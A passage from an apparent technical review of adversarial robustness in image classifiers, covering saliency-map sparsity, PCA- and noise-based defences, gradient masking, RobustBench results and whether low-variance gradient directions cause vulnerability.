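Some of the clarity of robust networks' saliency maps may be unrelated to a manifold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' first-order formula implies that training against L-infinity attacks penalises the gradient's L1 norm, which favours gradients with many values near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training. As the dataset and the network grow and the attack limit shrinks at suitable rates, the network approaches a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, minimises the sum of the gradient's average L1 norm and a measure of complexity. The theorem assumes that images have a positive probability density throughout the input region, so it does not involve a low-dimensional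 manifold.

In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, L-infinity training made the gradients sparser even when the perturbation limit was small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. L2 training did not make them sparser on the measure Lunk and colleagues used. But L2 training also produces clear maps, which Kim and colleagues describe as smoother and less sparse than L-infinity maps. Sparsity can therefore explain part of the appearance of L-infinity maps, but it doesn't explain why L2 maps are clear, which the manifold account could.

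### Testing which pixels a gradient highlights

People who use gradients as explanations usually assume that pixels with larger derivatives matter more for the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a measure called DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives. They then made one dataset that kept only the top k% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero, and trained a new network on each:

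DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking gives a DiffROAR of zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative for k below 40%, meaning that pixels with small derivatives were more useful for predicting the label than pixels with large ones. For adversarially trained networks it was positive, and it increased with the attack limit used in training. Standard fully connected networks scored higher than the standard ResNets, with positive values on photographs of house numbers and values near zero on Fashion-MNIST.

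Kim and colleagues had found similar results with an earlier version of the test, which compares the gradient's ranking with a random one. The gradient's score mostly rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, but it fell almost steadily as accuracy on unmodified images rose.

Both tests involve retraining, so they measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal an object's outline.

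Shah and colleagues made BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. One half of each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other half contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both halves, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

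Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient at one image highlights places where other images contain information about the label. A simplified version of the dataset shows that this differs from Li and colleagues' gradient leaking. Each example consists of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) everywhere. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network with the largest possible margin can have the same gradient pattern, with equal values in all the places where the label might appear.

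If an attacker can change each number by 0.35, the sum can fall by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is enough to reverse its sign. A classifier that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 resists this attack, and its gradient is non-zero only at the number that contains the label. A network trained adversarially with this limit had such a gradient. This gradient and the gradient of the sum both lie entirely in the five-dimensional subspace that contains the data, so the PCA proportion is 1 for both and cannot detect the leakage.

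### What a clean map can hide

The leaked gradient in this example is correct, because raising any of the first five numbers slightly raises the score. But a gradient shows which small changes would affect the output, whereas a user may want to know which pixels contain the evidence for the label. A noisy map can accurately show the network's sensitivity and still be useless for finding that evidence.

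Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold makes the saliency map clearer but discards some of this information. In Bordt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the tangent part held about 7% of the gradient's squared length, so it accounts for only about 7% of the first-order change in the score when an attacker steps directly against the full gradient.

Li and colleagues' planted-feature experiment is a more extreme case, because their networks classified images almost entirely by a faint signal in low-variance directions. Projecting the gradients onto the main principal directions would remove nearly all of the response to that signal. The remaining gradient might look like the object, especially after rescaling for display. A developer checking for a hidden watermark or camera artefact would then miss the feature the network relied on.

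The same problem can arise when a second network supplies the natural-looking directions. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to help construct counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that would change a classifier's decision. These networks are always separate from the classifier under study. The method can show a realistic change that affects the decision, but by design it avoids the unnatural changes that the classifier may be most sensitive to.

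Adversarial training changes the network itself, so it doesn't need projection. The clean map then describes the new network, and a developer can't use it to explain the old one. A clean map also isn't guaranteed to be more faithful. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. They also scored the maps' faithfulness (higher is better) by removing pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how fast accuracy dropped.

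| Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Map gives sufficient information (rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 |
| Trust in the classification (rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, ten ImageNet classes | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The participants strongly preferred the maps of the adversarially trained networks, but the faithfulness scores barely differed. The maps also increased trust in these networks, which were less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmodified images was 80.5% with adversarial training and 90.9% without. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps more stable under random noise, but less stable relative to changes in the network's output.

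These faithfulness results are less favourable to adversarial training than the DiffROAR results. The tests differ in whether they retrain a network and in which pixels they compare, so how much adversarial training improves a saliency map depends on what the user means by a faithful map.

### Gated networks and principal components

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) appears to contradict the claim that adversarial training aligns networks with the data. In its experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the weights of standard networks were more similar to the top principal components than the weights of adversarially trained networks were.

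Rao and colleagues used deep linearly gated networks, which have two parts. The first part applies only linear operations to the image, so each of its units has a single weight vector in pixel space and a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Each unit opens or closes a gate depending on which side of the boundary the image is on. The second part uses the open gates to compute the output. They calculated the dot products of the gates' weight vectors with the first 12 principal components of MNIST, which account for half of its variance, and the first 15 of Fashion-MNIST, which account for three quarters.

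Gate weights can align with the principal components even when the output gradient does not. Suppose the first coordinate is the main principal direction and two gates have weights (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each has 90% of its squared length in the main direction. If the output depends on the difference between the two gates, its gradient is proportional to (0, 2), which has no component in the main direction. Gates with boundaries far from an image also contribute little to the gradient there, because a small step does not open or close them. Rao and colleagues found that adversarial training moved many of the boundaries farther from the images, so a comparison that counts all gates equally can be especially misleading for adversarially trained networks.

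The comparison is also limited because its formula does not divide by the length of the weight vectors, so longer vectors appear more aligned even at the same angle. The formula also omits the middle principal components, which individually contribute the most to adversarial perturbations, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*.

Differences in training may also contribute. In this comparison, adversarial training lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy on unmodified images from 97.7% to 66.4% on MNIST and from 88.6% to 62.6% on Fashion-MNIST. These networks may therefore be excessively robust, a condition under which perceptual alignment declined in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The use of digits is a less likely explanation, given Bordt and colleagues' results on artificial digits.

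The conflict most likely comes from measuring different quantities, gate weights in one case and output gradients in the other. The gated architecture and the loss of accuracy could also contribute. Computing the PCA proportion of the output gradients for the same trained networks would help separate these explanations.

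## Defences that reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient

Adversarial training raises the on-manifold share of the gradient as a side effect. Other defences are meant to control the gradient's direction directly. Melamed and colleagues recommend small initial weights and weight decay, and Haldar and colleagues tried second-order training. Researchers have also altered the training images, penalised off-manifold gradients, and projected test images onto a model of the data. Most of these methods need less computation than adversarial training and did well in their first tests, but did worse against stronger attacks.

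### Projecting the training images and adding noise

Li and colleagues change only the training images. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the average training image, the principal directions v₁, …, v_D and their variances λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D.
2. Subtract the average image from each training image and take the dot product of the result with each direction vᵢ. Call this component aᵢ.
3. Set aᵢ to zero for every i greater than d.
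4. For the next m directions, from d + 1 to d + m, replace the zero with random noise, aᵢ = c√λᵢ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
5. Rebuild the image by adding all the aᵢvᵢ to the average image.

The network then trains in the usual way on the rebuilt images and their original labels. At test time it receives unmodified images.

Step 3 deletes the faint features, so the network cannot learn to use them. But the projected images don't vary beyond the first d directions, so the training loss does not constrain how the network responds there. Step 4 adds that constraint by adding noise in the remaining directions. The noise is unrelated to the label, so a network that responds to it makes more mistakes. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, noise of standard deviation s along a direction with weight w adds s²w² to the average loss, which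 works like weight decay on that direction alone.

In the earlier example with one broad and one faint feature, step 3 removes the faint feature and leaves its weight at its initial value. Step 4 then pushes that weight towards zero. The classifier then uses only the broad feature, which makes it more robust but less accurate.

Li and colleagues used m = 10 and c = 10, so the noise has 100 times the images' original variance in those ten directions. On CIFAR-10 with d = 300, the noise variance is at least 5% of the images' total variance. They chose few directions because random samples cover a small subspace more thoroughly. The gradient also shrank along other deleted directions, perhaps because a convolutional filter that becomes insensitive to one fine pattern also becomes insensitive to others of similar frequency.

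### Robustness and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues tested the full algorithm ("noise" in the table) and a version without step 4 ("PCA"), with d = 800 and d = 300. They compared both with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. They measured robustness with the Carlini-Wagner attack, the strongest of the four they tried, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the classification.

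| Training | DenseNet error | Mean gradient norm | α₃₀₀ | Mean perturbation norm | Wide-ResNet error | Mean perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.92% | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 9.08% | 0.113 |
| PCA-800 | 6.97% | 0.123 | 0.244 | 0.160 | 9.70% | 0.193 |
| Noise-800 | 8.82% | 0.140 | 0.460 | 0.208 | 10.49% | 0.251 |
| PCA-300 | 11.71% | 0.075 | 0.713 | 0.256 | 13.75% | 0.308 |
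| Noise-300 | 16.53% | 0.060 | 0.942 | 0.308 | 19.09% | 0.320 |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 0.009 | 0.416 | 0.664 | 19.37% | 0.725 |

(The gradient norm and α₃₀₀ are for the DenseNet.)

Noise-300 made the DenseNet's mean perturbation norm 3.4 times as large, but nearly tripled its error. With TRADES, the norm was 0.664, more than double that of noise-300, and the error was another five percentage points higher. On the Wide-ResNet, noise-300 and TRADES have nearly the same error, but TRADES is more than twice as robust. The Wide-ResNet results at d = 300 therefore do not support Li and colleagues' description of their method as a compromise that sacrifices less accuracy. Adding the noise to PCA-300 on that network reduced accuracy by five percentage points and lengthened the perturbations by only 4%.

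The first-order formula suggests why the defence levels off at about 0.3. Dividing the perturbation norm by √α₃₀₀ gives a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary within the top 300 directions. For the DenseNet, this distance is 0.45 after standard training, between 0.30 and 0.32 for all four versions of the defence, and 1.03 for TRADES. The defence makes it harder to reach the boundary by leaving the subspace, but it does not move the boundary farther away within the subspace and may bring it closer. With α₃₀₀ at 0.942, removing the rest of the off-manifold gradient would lengthen the perturbation by only about 3%. TRADES leaves more than half of the gradient's squared length outside the subspace, but its gradient is nearly seven times shorter than that of noise-300.

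One comparison in the table seems to show that the gradient's direction matters more for robustness than its length. The noise-800 DenseNet has a larger gradient than the PCA-800 DenseNet (0.140 against 0.123), yet it is more robust (0.208 against 0.160). Li and colleagues argue that only the reduction in gradient leaking can explain this. But for an attacker who can move in any direction, the first-order distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖g‖, which doesn't depend on the direction of the gradient g. If g is longer and the boundary is farther away, either |f(x)| must also be larger or the first-order estimate must be inaccurate.

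It is also possible that g is not longer. Li and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss, which is tiny for images the network classifies confidently and much larger for images it gets wrong. The noise-800 network makes 27% more errors than the PCA-800 network. If the average includes misclassified images, the extra errors alone could account for a 14% increase in the mean gradient norm. On the Wide-ResNet, adding noise made the gradient shorter, so there is no increase to explain.

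### The MMC loss and gradient masking

Li and colleagues also combined the projection with the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, without noise. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced this loss. It assigns each class a fixed point in the network's final feature space and penalises the squared distance between an image's features and its class's point. The table shows accuracy under PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

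| Training | No attack | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% | 26.9% |
| MMC with PCA-500 | 90.3% | 42.5% | 24.9% | 41.4% |
| MMC with PCA-300 | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.0% | 50.5% | 48.9% | 66.6% |
| Adversarial training with MMC | 83.3% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 60.9% |

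Against a ten-step attack, MMC with PCA-500 is eight points less accurate than adversarial training, but it is six points more accurate on unmodified images. With 50 steps, its accuracy drops from 42.5% to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy drops only from 50.5% to 48.9%. The longer attack therefore found an adversarial example within the same perturbation limit for about two in five of the images that had survived the shorter attack on MMC with PCA-500.

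A large drop like this can be a sign of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, most tiny changes to the input don't affect the output. The input gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and an attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient can find such changes easily.

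In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, extra steps kept finding adversarial examples, so the gradients were still of some use to the attack. The results do not indicate that 50 steps were enough, so 24.9% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The results at larger perturbation limits also suggest that the attack was getting stuck. For MMC with PCA-300, accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack was 20.1% at a limit of 16/255 and 14.8% at 32/255, where an attacker can change every pixel value by about an eighth of its full range. Ordinary adversarial training had only 8.2% accuracy at that limit.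 Adversarial training with the MMC loss showed a similar plateau, at 27.8%, so the loss is a more likely cause than the PCA projection.

Even against the standard network, the untargeted attack missed some adversarial examples. It failed on 3.8% of the images, but the targeted attack succeeded on all of them, and any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) includes the MMC loss among its case studies of adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists a network from the MMC paper with 43.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The network's ordinary accuracy of 80.89% suggests that it was adversarially trained. If so, even with adversarial training, MMC does no better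 than plain PGD training, which has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, though with a larger network.

### Penalising the gradient's direction

Instead of altering the images, one can add a penalty on off-manifold gradients to the training loss. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*. They projected MNIST onto 28 principal components, so that the data lay exactly in a known subspace, and trained small fully connected networks to minimise

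classification loss + α‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖,

where Pg is the gradient's projection onto the subspace and α sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio equals 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the subspace and grows as the off-manifold share increases.

The penalty worked as intended, making the gradient slightly more on-manifold than adversarial training did. But it improved accuracy only slightly under the one-step fast gradient sign attack and PGD, while adversarial training improved it much more. Geyer and colleagues conclude that the network remains vulnerable to PGD. They tried no stronger attack, but a stronger one could only lower the accuracy further, which would not change their conclusion.

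Geyer and colleagues suggest that a flat model of the manifold can protect against a one-step attack but not against one that takes several steps. Another possible reason is that the penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network can reduce it by lengthening the on-manifold part without shortening the off-manifold part. Suppose an image has a score of 1 and a gradient with an on-manifold part of length 1 and an off-manifold part of length 9.5. If the on-manifold part grows to 95, the ratio of the full gradient's length to that of its on-manifold part falls from 9.6 to 1.005, almost its minimum, but the first-order distance to the boundary also falls, from 0.10 to 0.01.

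*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the input gradient with the image itself, using a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It applies the same penalty to the features in the first few layers. If the gradient is parallel to the image, small perturbations perpendicular to the image have no first-order effect on the loss. Moving parallel to the image mostly changes its contrast, which seldom changes what the image shows. The paper calls the perpendicular directions "tangential", but they are tangent to a sphere around the origin, not to the data manifold.

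The experiments used small convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 images that all the compared networks classified correctly. In the table, APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and Square is an attack that uses no gradients.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| APGD, untargeted | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
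| APGD, targeted | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Square | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

DeepDefense is much more robust than adversarial training under PGD but less robust under targeted APGD. PGD was a stronger attack than untargeted APGD on the adversarially trained network but a weaker one on DeepDefense, which suggests that DeepDefense's gradients mislead PGD more than APGD. DeepDefense's resistance to Square suggests that gradient masking is not the whole explanation, because Square does not use gradients. But Lin and colleagues report neither the perturbation limits nor the number of queries Square made, so the attack may have been weak.

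The AutoAttack figures cannot be right for the same limit. They give the standard network an accuracy of 86.3%, but AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0.1%. The most informative result is therefore the 19.4% accuracy under targeted APGD, which varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images. In the first regularised layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training images but 0.54 on test images, so only about 29% of the squared length lay in the intended direction on test images.

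RobustBench includes an earlier method of this kind, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which trains a network so that its input gradient resembles a natural image. The network's ordinary accuracy is 93.79%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.26%. Another defence, manifold regularization, has a robust accuracy of 1.35%. A training penalty designed to bring the gradient or the output closer to the structure of the data can therefore leave a network with almost no robustness.

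More recently, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, add a manifold penalty to the attack used in adversarial training. They study datasets in which some classes have very few images. They train a small generator to model each class's features, and penalize the attack for producing features far from those the generator can make. They report better robustness under AutoAttack than with earlier adversarial training methods, but the full method also spreads the classes apart more evenly, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Their theorem that the method controls the risk from all attacks assumes that images far from the manifold are very improbable. This assumption holds for natural images but not necessarily for attacks, because an attacker can deliberately choose an improbable image.

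### Projecting test images

A simpler way to remove the off-manifold gradient is to project every image onto the principal subspace before classifying it. If P is the projection, the network computes f(Px), and by the chain rule its input gradient is Pg, where g is the gradient of f at Px. The PCA proportion is then 1 for every image, and a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace does not change the output.

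*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed PCA as a defence of this kind and reported that it made attacks harder. The protection can still be limited, because an attacker who knows about the projection can search within the subspace. Rough estimates for Li and colleagues' DenseNets suggest that projecting test images onto 300 directions would increase the standard network's distance to the boundary from 0.09 to 0.45. But a network trained on projected images seems to rely more on the faint features that remain. For the network trained on images projected onto 300 directions (PCA-300), projecting the test images too would raise the distance only from 0.26 to 0.30. Using fewer directions removes more of these features but also more of the information needed to recognise the object.

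In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared PCA with sparse PCA under stronger attacks. In sparse PCA, each component uses only a few pixels, here about 5% of them. They kept 100 to 200 components and trained a small network on each version of the data. They then attacked the networks with methods that included 40-step PGD, computing gradients through the projection.

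On MNIST, under the one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The difference was larger still under PGD. Sparse PCA also had a substantial advantage in distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, although accuracy was lower overall.

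Steunou and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient's L1 norm. The size of the off-subspace part cannot explain it, because both projections confine the gradient to a subspace of the same dimension. If a component of length 1 is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel has a weight of 1/28, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 can change the component by 2.8. If the component is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, the same attacker can change it by only about 0.62. For a linear classifier, the L1 norm gives an exact guarantee, since no L-infinity perturbation smaller than the score divided by that norm can change the classification. Steunou and colleagues did not compare sparse PCA with adversarial training.

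Generative models can replace the flat subspace with a curved one. Defense-GAN, for example, searches the images that a generative adversarial network can produce for the one most similar to the input, and classifies that image instead. Defences based on diffusion models add noise to the input, then use the model to remove the noise, with the aim of removing the adversarial perturbation too. Li and colleagues note that part of Defense-GAN's apparent robustness comes from masked gradients and that it was evaluated only on MNIST.

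These defences are hard to test because the attacker has to compute gradients through a long search or a random process. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends attacking the preprocessing and the classifier as a single function. RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop. According to its rules, such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, although some have proven guarantees. The leaderboard therefore can't show how well projection with a GAN or a diffusion model works.

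### Detecting adversarial images with PCA

PCA can also be used to recognise adversarial images and recover their correct labels. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) tested this in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*. They applied PCA to each image separately, treating its rows of pixels as the data points, and removed the components one at a time, starting with the weakest, until the network's prediction changed. They recorded the number of components remaining and the score of the new class. A simple classifier used these two numbers to classify the image as adversarial or clean. If the result was adversarial, the defence returned the new class as the label.

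They used 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18. The last column shows how often the correct class had the second-highest score for the adversarial image, before they removed any components.

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Correct label recovered | Second-highest class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD, limit 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
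| Fast gradient sign, limit 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Fast gradient sign, limit 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% | 2.8% |

The defence worked best against the sophisticated Carlini-Wagner attack and worst against the simple fast gradient sign method. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the perturbation, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the correct class is still a close second and almost any small change to the image can restore the correct label. The other attacks go farther past the boundary. The perfect score against Carlini-Wagner therefore reflects where the attack stops more than it reflects the manifold, and an attacker could avoid the defence by making the perturbation slightly larger. Gupte and colleagues also suspect that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it.

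### The best results of 2025 and 2026

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers trained this very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

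Small networks give a fairer comparison with Li and colleagues' results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. The best MMC network without adversarial training had 29.2% under a weaker attack. For the ResNet-18, the other attacks in AutoAttack found no additional adversarial examples after APGD, which is consistent with an absence of gradient masking. Fast adversarial training also reduces the computational advantage that Li and colleagues claimed over adversarial training.

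Noise-300 has also lost its accuracy advantage. In 2020, it made fewer errors than TRADES on the DenseNet. But Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench average 93.65% ordinary accuracy, ten points above noise-300. Adversarial training still lowers accuracy, since the best networks without it reach 99.5%. Bunzel also reports an average robust accuracy of 76.36% for 20 networks at an L2 limit of 0.5. The noise-300 DenseNet had a median perturbation norm of 0.265, so if the two studies used the same pixel scale, it would classify fewer than half of the images correctly at that limit.

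MeanSparse, a method near the top of the leaderboard, resembles the removal of low-variance directions. It suppresses small deviations of an adversarially trained network's hidden features from their averages. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in each of three cases, two on CIFAR-10 and one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. But the suppression also blocks gradients, so evaluators adapted the attack to use a smooth substitute for this step when computing derivatives.

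| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adapted attack lowered the network's robust accuracy below its level without MeanSparse. Bunzel still treats 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record, but the unmodified network's 73.71% is better supported.

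## Do off-manifold gradients cause vulnerability or only accompany it?

Adversarial training is not designed to change the gradient's direction, yet it has made networks far more robust than the defences that are. Off-manifold gradients could therefore be a by-product of some other weakness that adversarial training corrects, or a cause of vulnerability that the other defences only partly removed. Three narrower questions are easier to test. Is a large off-manifold gradient enough to make a network vulnerable? Can a network be vulnerable without one? Does removing the off-manifold gradient make a vulnerable network robust?

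### Making a robust classifier vulnerable

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, address the first question by starting from a fairly robust classifier and building another that classifies natural images equally well but fails under imperceptible changes.

For a linear classifier with score w·x, suppose that u is a unit vector along which images never vary, so that u·x = 0 for every image once the average has been subtracted. Replacing w with

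w′ = w + ku

leaves every image's score unchanged. But the distance from an image to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Tanay and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s and used the last principal component as u. For values of k up to 100, the error rate stayed at 2.0% while ever smaller perturbations along u fooled the classifier.

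They then applied the idea to photographs of house numbers, where no pixel is constant. They edited only the first layer of a four-layer fully connected network, so that the 32 lowest-variance directions of the images drove the 32 highest-variance directions of the layer's output. A small step along the lowest-variance image direction moved the layer's main output 40 times as far as before. Test accuracy remained 92.0%, but the median L2 norm of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

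The same edit can be made in a separate layer placed in front of a classifier. For CIFAR-10, Tanay and colleagues built a linear layer that leaves ordinary images almost unchanged but turns a suitably perturbed image into a completely different picture. Any classifier that receives its input through this layer becomes vulnerable, even though its own weights are unchanged.

These edits are good evidence that a steep response along low-variance directions is enough to cause vulnerability, because accuracy and all the later layers stayed the same. The presence of low-variance components in the data is not sufficient, although Tanay and colleagues say it is, because the original house-number network had the same data and was 22 times harder to fool. A large off-manifold share of the gradient is not sufficient either, because the boundary can still be far away if the whole gradient is short.

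Editing weights by hand does not show that ordinary training produces the same weakness. Tanay and colleagues came closer to showing this with a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They took a picture of an apple and kept only its components along the principal directions that hold the last 0.5% of the variance. They added this faint pattern to some training images and trained the network to assign those images to a target class. Accuracy on unmodified images was 94.9% when half the training images contained the pattern, compared with 95.2% when none did. Even when one training image in a thousand contained the pattern, adding it to test images made the network misclassify them. At one in ten thousand, the attack was much less effective.

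Standard training can therefore give a convolutional network a steep response to an imperceptible signal after only a few examples. But the researchers made the signal perfectly predictive, and about three times as strong as in 99% of ordinary images. The evidence about non-robust features bears on whether unmodified photographs contain anything comparable. Tanay and colleagues suggest that a network may classify natural images by robust features and still respond to other features that natural images never activate, which would explain how it can be both accurate and vulnerable.

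### Errors on two concentric spheres

A network can also be vulnerable to perturbations that stay on the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional manifold, so only one direction at each point leads off it. They attacked the networks with PGD, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step.

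A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier for this dataset has the same problem unless its error rate is extremely low. If a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

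Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10, and one error in 10 million limits it to 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, whichever point we call the pole. Packing the errors into a cap around one pole keeps them as far as possible from everything else, but a cap with 1% of the area still reaches almost to the equator.

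Training can introduce such errors into a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues started one network from weights that classified every point on both spheres correctly. During training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

The spheres prove that off-manifold movement is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability in general, but they are a poor model of photographs. The estimated dimension of CIFAR-10 is at most a few tens. On a 30-dimensional sphere, the formula allows an average distance of 0.42 to the nearest error at an error rate of 1%, and in the experiments the attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

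Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues tested how this matters by constructing hypothetical sets of errors for MNIST, each containing all the images beyond some threshold along one direction. A set along a top principal direction could contain 1% of the images and still be an average distance of 6.59 from an image, while a set along a low-variance direction contained only 0.01% of the images but was an average of 0.084 away. A real convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3, so it could have been much more robust with the same accuracy. For images, the direction in which the errors lie therefore matters at least as much as their number, so low-variance directions may still help explain adversarial vulnerability.

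### Adversarial examples that stay on an image manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for adversarial examples on the image manifold. They claim that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that others exist on it. They also claim that resisting on-manifold examples amounts to classifying new images correctly, and that resisting ordinary ones does not conflict with accuracy.

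To test the first claim, they made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same with handwritten characters, using each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold.

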